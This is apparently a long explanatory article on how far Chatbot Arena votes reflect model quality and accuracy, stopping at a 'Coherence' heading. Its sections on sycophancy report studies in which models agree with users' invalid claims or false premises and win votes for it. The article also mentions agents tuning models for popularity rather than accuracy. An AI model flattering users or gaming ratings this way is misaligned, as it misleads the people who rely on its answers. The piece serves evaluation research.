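Arena rejected the charge that it had an unstated policy of private testing. LMSYS (2024) had published rules in March 2024 that let companies test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised to say explicitly that every company may test several variants, and to list the models it retires. That list began on 15 June 2025, according to Arena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

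The October 2026 copy of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several private variants of a model. If a company later releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ.

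These rules deal with lucky votes and mismatched versions like Maverick. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private result permanently and capping the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena still shares the results of anonymous tests only with the company whose model was tested. Outsiders therefore cannot count the discarded variants or calculate the inflation for a particular model, but they can leave out preliminary scores.

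### Careless votes and honest disagreement

Visitors to Arena have little reason to vote carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 55,000 Arena votes, replaced some of them with random ones and refitted the ranking. With 1% random votes, none of the three models they followed moved more than two places. With 10%, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, a Mistral model fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

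Random votes pull all the ratings closer together without favouring any model. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40 and a tenth of the votes become random, the expected split is 59 to 41, and A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 63. The two models that moved five places went in opposite directions, which looks more like chance than a consistent bias. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so each had few votes.

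Careful voters disagree too, especially on open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to assess answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across criteria and pairs of models.

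This makes careless voters hard to remove. On a question about education policy, someone who clicks at random looks much like someone with unusual but sincere views. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings that each user's votes imply, since people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. They also suggest asking voters for reasons, which might make them think harder.

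Several research teams have shown that deliberate manipulation can also change a ranking. Arena screens for bots and suspicious voting patterns, but readers cannot tell from the published ratings whether any manipulation got through.

### How much a few votes can matter

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the change.

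Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, it had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote pulls on a rating in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up.

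Other rankings are fragile too. Huang and colleagues could change the top of a basketball ranking by removing 17 of 109,892 games, and the top of an Arena ranking judged by a language model by removing 9 of 49,938 votes. The most robust ranking came from MT-bench, in which experts compared answers to 80 carefully written questions. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the top. They attribute this to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also covered only six models, and leaders are harder to swap when the gap between them is wide.

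The test finds the worst possible votes to remove, so it does not show that random errors usually change the leader. A change of leader also affects a validation less when it includes more models. If a label-free score matches the human ranking perfectly and the top two models then swap places, ρ falls by only 0.0015 with 20 models, but by 0.2 with four. A validator can measure the effect by repeatedly drawing new ratings from within the published uncertainty and recalculating ρ. If ρ varies widely, the validation needs more models or models whose ratings are further apart.

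### Length, formatting and tone

Carelessness favours no particular model, but taste does. Arena estimates the effect of taste with the regression that it uses for style control. In 2025 it added emoji and tone to the original measures of length and formatting, after using a language model to classify the tone of each conversation from very negative to very positive. Arena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives these coefficients, where a positive number means that the feature helps an answer win:

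| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Bold text | 0.014 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

The coefficient for length is more than five times as large as any other. Emoji have almost no independent effect, so the experimental Maverick's popularity probably came more from its long, enthusiastic answers.

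The raw win rates make tone look more important than the regression does, but they do not adjust for which models wrote the answers. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost to very negative answers 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. If stronger models tend to be more cheerful, part of their advantage shows up in these figures as an effect of tone. The regression compares models and features together, which may be why its estimates for tone are small.

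Arena's classifier labels "calm, factual, straightforward" language as neutral, so voters seem to favour warmth over the plain tone that suits many factual answers. The categories measure warmth, not confidence, so they cannot show whether voters reward a model for sounding sure of itself.

When Arena controls for style, the changes in its ranking show which models gain from presentation. When the controls included tone and emoji, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Like ordinary style control, this adjustment can also remove some credit for quality.

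### Agreement with the user

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should not. Agreement alone is poor evidence of sycophancy, because a model should agree with a user who is right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They took conversations from Arena and two other collections of human preferences, keeping those in which the user had made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and rated each answer from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Its labels matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time in a check on 299 examples.

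In the 12,759 Arena examples, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time and equally agreeable 51.8% of the time. When the answers differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 60 rating points. The effect on a model's overall rating must be much smaller, because the answers were equally agreeable in about half of the examples and many prompts contain no claim.

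The difference varied with the kind of claim:

| Claims by the user | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Voters who care about accuracy should prefer agreement with a valid factual claim, so the 14.2-point preference is no sign of bias. The 23.4-point preference for agreement with invalid moral claims is more worrying. It disappears in the other dataset, Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values and comes from annotators in five countries, so it is not a fixed feature of human judgment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters choose what they like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more explicitly about values.

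Their comparison does not control for length or model identity, so some of the preference for agreement may have other causes. Experiments can rule those out. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people to one of the resulting versions. Half discussed policy questions with it, and half used it for feedback on emails. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong or alternative answer to TruthfulQA questions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

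Participants nevertheless rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version. People seem to have penalized disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary version was already quite agreeable.

These participants rated one version each, whereas Arena's voters compare two answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is closer to Arena's setup. In its fifth study, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but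 they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Arena's style control has no term for agreement with the user, so agreement can still raise a model's style-controlled rating. Researchers with access to the conversations can compare votes on prompts where the user is right with votes on prompts where the user is wrong, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. If a model does better when users are wrong, agreeing with them may be helping it. Researchers with only the published ratings can test the models for sycophancy and see whether the most agreeable ones rank higher than their other results would predict.

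### Rising standards and changing prompts

Voters' standards also change. A rise in "both are bad" votes could mean that the models got worse, that prompts got harder or that voters became more demanding. To separate these explanations, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* used only dated versions that companies promise not to alter and models whose published weights cannot change. This left 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, and a regression followed each pair over time:

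"both are bad" vote = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023 + error

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so β, the monthly rise of 1.71 points, reflects only changed verdicts on the same pair. The average share was 17.1%. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

Neither harder prompts nor a change in who was voting seems to explain this increase. It was still 1.30 points a month on easy English questions, and the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month. The study identified voters by network address, which several people can share, but its narrowest comparison, of the same address judging the same pair at least a month apart, gave a similar 2.30 points a month. The data end in August 2024 and do not show whether voters raised their standards or just read more closely.

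When "both are bad" votes count as ties, this drift narrows the gaps between ratings. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of decisive votes, the 2024 average. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes, roughly the change seen in 2024, its lead shrinks from about 82 points to 65. The models stay in the same order, so a rank correlation barely changes.

The share of "both are bad" votes is a very misleading measure of quality. By this measure, 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes appeared to get worse. The remedy is to estimate the monthly drift from pairs that do not include the model being measured, then subtract it. This cut the average trend for the 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

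Changes in what people ask are a greater threat to model rankings. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in English fell from more than 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025. Newer models are rated on the new mix of prompts, while retired models keep ratings based on the old one. By their count, 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

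They simulated the consequences with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When the prompts shifted from the first task to the second, removing D halfway through produced a different final order than keeping it. The ranking missed D's strength on the second task, and D's absence also changed the other models' positions. Validators can reduce this problem by choosing models that were active in the same months, or by using the ranking for a single language or type of prompt.

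### False matches and noise

Random errors in the human ranking, such as careless votes, honest disagreement and luck in choosing among equal variants, usually make its correlation with a label-free score look weaker than it is. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of S and the errors have a standard deviation of E, the expected correlation shrinks by a factor of about √(S² / (S² + E²)). With S at 60 points and E at 11, a true correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.79. For a group of similar models with S at 10 and the same E, it becomes 0.54. A low correlation among the leading models may therefore be due more to errors in the votes than to a flaw in the label-free score.

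However, the companies that privately test the most variants also tend to have the strongest models, so choosing variants that scored well by luck may push already strong models a little higher in the ranking. This could slightly improve the ranking's match with any score that rises with general ability. Similarly, if retired models are rated too low because they never faced newer kinds of prompts, any score that favours recent models will match the ranking better than it should.

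A larger false match needs a feature that affects both the votes and the label-free score. Length is the most obvious candidate, because longer answers win votes and log-probabilities depend on length. If the ratings and the score each correlate at 0.6 with length and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.36 with each other. Formatting and tone could have the same effect. A model trained to answer in a uniformly cheerful style may please voters, and its answers may also be easier to predict from one another.

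Sycophancy creates this risk mainly when the questions used for the label-free score contain the user's opinion, because a model that repeats the opinion may be both popular and easy to predict. With neutral questions, voters would still reward agreement, but agreement would have little effect on the score, so the bias would mostly act as noise.

A validator can test for shared style by calculating ρ against the Arena ranking with and without style control. If the correlation is much lower with style control, presentation probably accounts for part of the match, although the adjustment may also have removed some real quality. To test whether the match depends on agreement with the user, the validator can compute the label-free score with and without the user's opinion in each question. If the score matches the human ranking only when the opinion is included, the match probably does depend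 on agreement.

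## How much human preference rankings say about accuracy

Even an unbiased count of votes shows only what people prefer, and they may prefer wrong answers. Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on how much this matters. Arena checked the facts in a sample of its own battles and found only a weak positive correlation between how much people like a model and how factual it is. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) reports that pairwise comparisons rank models in nearly the same order as their accuracy on labelled tests, with rank correlations above 0.9.

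### Arena's factuality audit

Arena's audit, published in July 2026, covers more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 battles on the text leaderboard and more than 700,000 claims from about 40,000 battles between models with web search. The audit counts only claims that can be checked on the web, which excludes opinions and the details of invented stories.

Arena uses a set of verified claims to correct its search agents' probability estimates, so that about 80% of the claims rated at 0.8 should be true. It then averages the corrected estimates for each answer, so an answer whose four claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 scores 0.81.

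Arena uses these averages to decide each battle a second time, on factuality alone. If the two answers average m_A and m_B, A's result is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(m_A − m_B)/T))

The result runs from 0 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win, and the constant T controls how much a given difference in average truth counts. If T were 0.05, an answer averaging 0.95 would score 0.88 against one averaging 0.85. Arena set T so that these results vary as much as the human votes do. Most votes are outright wins or losses, so a modest difference presumably often counts as a clear win.

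Some answers contain no checkable claims, and Arena has separate rules for them:

| Which answers contain checkable claims | Result on factuality |
|---|---|
| Both | The formula decides |
| Only one, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | The answer with the claims loses |
| Neither | The battle does not count |

At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Text answers averaged five claims, and 87% of all claims in text battles were true. A typical pair of answers therefore contains ten claims, one or two of them false, and a voter who wants to reward accuracy has to find the false ones. Models did best on mathematics and worst on legal and government questions.

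Arena calls preference and factuality "largely orthogonal", meaning that you can infer little about one from the other. It points out that a refusal contains no errors but wins few votes. A long answer full of factual claims may look thorough and win, although each extra claim adds a chance of error.

### The composite rating

Arena's factuality setting fits a single set of ratings to the votes and the factuality results together. It chooses the ratings that minimize this sum, plus a small penalty on extreme values:

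(1 − w) × misfit to the votes + w × misfit to the factuality results

Each misfit is the negative log-likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, and w is the weight on factuality, 25% by default.

Suppose A wins 60% of the votes against B but only 40% on factuality. If each misfit is an average over its own battles, the best fit for two models is the weighted average of the two results. With a 25% weight on factuality, that is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. A then leads by 400 × log10(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points, compared with 70 on votes alone. At a weight of 50% the two models would be level, and at 100% A would be 70 points behind.

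Arena chose 25% because that is enough to keep careless models from the top without overriding what people find useful. Arena calls its fact-checking "very pedantic" and argues that few people would trade a detailed answer that is 90% true for a nearly empty one that is 100% true.

Arena varied the weight on factuality from 0 to 100% to see which models gain from it. As the weight rose, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models fell too, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 were exceptions.

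Newer models from the same company can also be more popular without being more factual. Nearly every company's models have become more popular over time, but the factuality of Google's and Anthropic's changed little over the year before the audit. The Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual, despite newer releases. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained the most factual Opus model until version 4.8. Only OpenAI improved steadily on both measures. A new version's greater popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is more factual.

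### Accuracy rankings from pairwise contests

Remeli and Hardt used five standard tests with known answers, and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out a reply. Between 10 and 27 models answered each test. A judge then saw two models' answers to the same question, but not the answer key, and picked the one it was more confident was right. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' measured accuracy.

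All the judges were language models, so the study contains no evidence about how people vote. The table gives Kendall's tau between the pairwise ranking and the accuracy ranking for three of the five judges:

| Test | Models ranked | gpt-oss-20b as judge | o3 as judge | Phi-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
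| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 13 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

The figure of 0.9 is Spearman's ρ on four of the five tests, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge. It doesn't hold for SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts and is the closest of the five to what Arena audited. gpt-oss-20b itself answers only 4.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and as a judge it put about a fifth of the model pairs in the wrong order. OpenAI's o3, which answers 59.3% correctly, ranked the models much better. Microsoft's Phi-4, which answers 4.5% correctly, did only slightly better than chance.

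A judge can check a calculation by working through it, but can confirm an isolated fact only by knowing it or looking it up. Arena's visitors must often lack the knowledge to judge an answer, because people tend to ask about things they do not know.

Comparing answers worked better for gpt-oss-20b than labeling each one correct or incorrect. When Remeli and Hardt tested both methods on SimpleQA, comparing answers put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% for labeling. With o3, labeling worked slightly better.

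### Repeated text and other cues

In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not determine the winner. The more accurate model still tended to win. When Remeli and Hardt kept only these comparisons, the average tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68, which is far above chance.

They traced part of this to a fault they call echo, in which a model gives its final answer but keeps going, repeating a phrase or inventing further questions and answers. To test whether echo sways a judge, they took 500 pairs of answers without it and added three repetitions of the question and answer to one side. The judge, o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. It chose A 29% of the time when echo was added to A, and 81% when echo was added to B. In 108 pairs where exactly one answer was right, echo had no clear effect.

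Less accurate models also tended to echo more. On BIG-Bench Hard, echo appeared in none of GPT-4o's answers but in 97.8% of those from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. A judge that penalizes echo therefore ranks weak models lower even when their answers are correct, which helps the ranking match accuracy. The leading models on Arena presumably rarely echo, so voters there must rely on other cues, such as length, which may be less closely tied to accuracy.

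Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly. But Remeli and Hardt did not test any models tuned to win these particular contests.

### Why the two results differ

The judges only had to pick the answer more likely to be correct, and each question had one right answer. Arena's voters choose whichever answer they like better, for any reason, and about a quarter of text battles contain no checkable claim. In the rest, a voter may notice a false claim and still reasonably prefer that answer because the claim is a small detail in an otherwise useful reply.

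The two studies also measure truth differently. On a labelled test, a model gets credit only if it answers the question. In the audit, an answer that makes one safe claim can average almost 1, and it scores higher than an answer that makes twenty claims and gets one wrong. A model can therefore maximize its audit score by being evasive but lose votes for it, which weakens the correlation even if voters dislike falsehoods.

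The spread of ability matters as well. On SimpleQA, the accuracy of Remeli and Hardt's models ranged from about 4% to 54% of the questions they attempted. Current models on Arena presumably differ much less in factuality. If one measure varies only a fraction u as much as before, while the relationship and the scatter around it stay the same, a correlation of r becomes:

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.72 when the spread halves, and to 0.46 when it falls to a quarter. Remeli and Hardt also dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes the remaining models easier to rank. But restoring such models on GSM8K, which increased the number from 27 to 41, lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

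Finally, judge models vote differently from people. Arena reported in September 2026 that judge models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. Human votes have weaknesses too. For *Search Arena* (2025), three experts re-judged 100 battles between models with web search and agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random votes. The paper treats the winning answer as the one that suited the user better and does not claim that it was correct.

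### People's votes against labelled tests

Two studies help to separate these explanations by comparing people's votes with scores on labelled tests. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena, on 116 models. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people then voted between the resulting assistants.

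Both studies report Spearman's ρ between test scores and the human ranking. These are the figures without style control:

| Test | Compar:IA | RSI Arena (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad measure combining several tests | 0.72 (38 models) | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.75 (32) | 0.77 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.41 (12) | 0.82 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 0.70 (13) | – |
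| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 0.42 (17) | – |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | – | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | – | −0.30 |
| WildBench (chat answers scored by a judge model) | – | 0.95 |

The broad measure for Compar:IA is the Epoch Capabilities Index. For RSI Arena, it is a median over 12 tests of how far each model had closed the gap between the untrained base model and NVIDIA's own finished version.

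Correlations of about 0.7 fall between the two results from 2026. People voting on their own questions seem to follow accuracy less closely than judges told to look for it, but more closely than the audit suggests. The audit's weak correlation is therefore probably due partly to its measure, the average truth of claims, and partly to the voters. This comparison is rough because each study ranked different models.

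The RSI Arena figures are also very uncertain. With ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level. By a standard approximation, a ρ of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The intervals for the two mathematics competitions include moderate positive correlations, and those competitions have only 30 and 33 questions. The two studies' figures for SciCode, 0.41 and 0.82, show how much results from small samples can differ.

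Even the 0.77 for GPQA partly reflects whether models ended their answers in the required format, rather than what they knew. Two of the ten models omitted the required final line from most of their answers, often because their reasoning never finished, and scored 2.3% and 10.3%. People also rated both models among the bottom three, so failing to give a proper final answer probably lowered their ratings as well as their test scores.

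The model trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7% on the AIME mathematics test, far above the 21.7% of NVIDIA's version, but people ranked it eighth of ten. This is plausibly because it had learned to reason at great length before giving a short final answer. Voters did not see the reasoning, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the length limit, so the site had to ask the model for a final answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the same long reasoning can help a model on a test and lose it votes.

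Answer length correlated slightly more strongly with the human ranking than the broad test measure did (ρ = 0.78 versus 0.73), and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Length could therefore also explain the models' order.

### Popularity without better test scores

The second stage of RSI Arena gives stronger evidence, because it followed the same models over time. Each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained popularity relative to NVIDIA's unchanged version, even with style control. Their test scores barely moved, with a median gain equal to 2% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. Changes in popularity and test scores had a correlation of ρ = −0.19, so models that gained votes were no more likely to have gained accuracy.

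The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, moving from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so longer answers were not the only way to win more votes.

Popularity did not predict honesty either. After the first stage, nine of the ten models scored higher than NVIDIA's version on MASK, which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Yet voters ranked NVIDIA's version first when the rankings did not control for style.

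### Style control and accuracy

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether style control brings a human ranking closer to accuracy by comparing the Compar:IA ranking with seven labelled tests before and after adjusting for formatting. The correlation fell slightly on every test, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 on the Epoch index and from 0.753 to 0.741 on GPQA Diamond. All seven differences were within the margin of error, so the adjustment may have made no difference. Adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure as well lowered the correlation with the Epoch index further, to 0.635.

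Style control may fail to help because it also removes some credit for real quality. In RSI Arena, style control likewise barely changed the overall correlation with test scores, which was 0.72 with it and 0.73 without it. Someone validating a truthfulness score can't assume that the style-controlled ranking is more accurate.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared Compar:IA with Arena and found that their rankings without style control correlated at 0.79 on 49 models that appeared in both. Compar:IA's ranking therefore agrees almost as closely with GPQA Diamond as with Arena's ranking, although the comparisons cover different sets of models. A label-free score that correlated at 0.8 with Arena's ranking would match it about as well as a ranking from a second population of voters does.

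### Forecasting accuracy

Forecasts offer a different check on accuracy because a model cannot have memorized an answer that nobody knows yet. *ForecastBench* (2024) scored models on the probabilities they gave to future events and compared the results with the models' Arena ratings. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

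Models with higher Arena ratings tended to make more accurate forecasts. Ratings had a linear correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.003) with Brier scores, which are lower for more accurate forecasts, and accounted for about 46% of the variation in those scores. However, forecasts also improved with the estimated computing power used in training. Larger models may be better at both forecasting and pleasing voters, in which case the correlation does not show that voters recognize good judgment about the future.

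*ForecastBench* also extended the trend to estimate the Arena rating at which models would match superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The estimate was 1406, with a 95% interval from 1346 to 1633. Arena has since changed how it computes its ratings, so these figures can't be compared directly with the current leaderboard. The wide interval also shows that Arena ratings are of little use for estimating a model's forecasting skill beyond the range already tested.

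### Hallucination and false premises

Hallucination tests measure how often models present false content as true. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Its factuality questions come from sources such as Wikipedia and established newspapers. Its misinformation questions, drawn from satirical sites and online forums, contain a false premise that the model should reject. In a third set, models must debunk conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. Three language models judge each answer by majority vote, using a reference answer or an explanation of the false premise.

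*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) reported Giskard's first results, in which the highest-ranked models on Arena were not always the most resistant to hallucination. By December, Giskard had tested more models, and *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported that Arena ratings strongly predicted factuality on straightforward questions but had almost no link with resistance to false premises.

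This distinction is tentative because Giskard's summaries do not fully agree. Elsewhere in the same article, Berenstein lists misinformation among the areas where more capable models are safer. But Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, lists hallucination as an exception to the general tendency for models with higher Arena ratings to be safer. Across all of Giskard's safety tests combined, Arena ratings explain 30% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55.

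If the distinction holds, it would help explain why human votes can agree fairly well with GPQA but poorly with the truth of claims in conversation. Exam questions rarely rest on a mistake by the person asking. Berenstein suggests sycophancy is responsible, because voters prefer models that do not contradict them. Le Jeune and colleagues found that 10 of 17 models became significantly worse at debunking a false or controversial claim, by up to 15%, when the user stated it with more confidence.

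This can happen even if voters don't want flattery. One test question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the elections. A model replied with details of a nonexistent secret agreement between France and Italy. Someone who asks such a question sincerely probably believes the premise, and so has little reason to doubt an answer that fills in the details.

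## Scoring a model by how well its answers predict one another

This kind of score is based on the idea that accurate answers fit together, so a judge model should be able to predict them easily from one another. The method was first developed to label data rather than rank models. Wen and colleagues wanted to train a language model to tell true claims from false ones without giving it any correct labels. They started with a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of true/false labels that this model can most easily predict from one another.

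### Mutual predictability

Let D be a set of claims x_i with labels y_i. To compute mutual predictability, hide one label, show the model all the other labelled claims, and record the probability it gives to the hidden label. Then do the same for every other label and add up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled claims)

The sum is close to zero when a single idea, such as "the arithmetic is correct", lets the model infer each label from the rest. However, labelling every claim "true" also makes the labels easy to predict. Wen and colleagues therefore added a consistency rule. Two different answers to the same question cannot both be true, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is:

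U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the contradictions, and α, usually 50, sets how much predictability matters relative to them.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. The probabilities below are invented. Each contradictory pair counts twice, as in the formula.

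| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label given the rest | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the second row are as consistent as those in the first, but they mark lying and cheating as better. They score lower only because the pretrained model already associates honesty with harmlessness. The last row scores highest despite its contradictions because the penalty for them is small. Wen and colleagues had the same problem in practice, so their search fixes contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty.

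The search starts with about eight random labels and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a claim, favouring unlabelled claims that are logically linked to labelled ones.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

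The fourth step lets the search move away from a poor early set of labels. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first iteration, but only about a 1% chance after 2,560 iterations.

### Results, and the poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three sets of claims. For TruthfulQA, the model had to label answers as true or false. For GSM8K, it had to label solutions to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. For Alpaca, it had to say which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. They trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and measured accuracy on new examples:

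| Test | Before training (approximate) | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

Each reference label for Alpaca came from one human annotator, and accuracy on Alpaca means agreement with the majority of four people. Accuracy there therefore measures preference, so the same algorithm can recover either truth or human preference, depending on the task.

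Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun. ICM can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. Truth is evidently salient enough in school mathematics, but it may not be in philosophy.

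Later work casts doubt on how much of the success comes from mutual predictability. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same data in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between using no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Presumably the examples help mainly by making the task clear. Bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions in one round become its examples in the next, closed 83–100% of the gap when combined with the consistency rule. Neither method directly maximizes mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may raise it.

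Another weakness of the TruthfulQA result, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, is that the consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers must share a label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same correct label, so the rule makes the model accept or reject all four together. A model that recognizes London as a capital can then reject the other three without knowing anything about them. Wen and colleagues' TruthfulQA results were only moderately worse without the rule, so the leaked labels probably explain only part of the gain.

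ICM was also hard to reproduce. One of Wen's co-authors had replicated it with separate code. But when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without an answer key would not have known when to stop the run.

### Coherence

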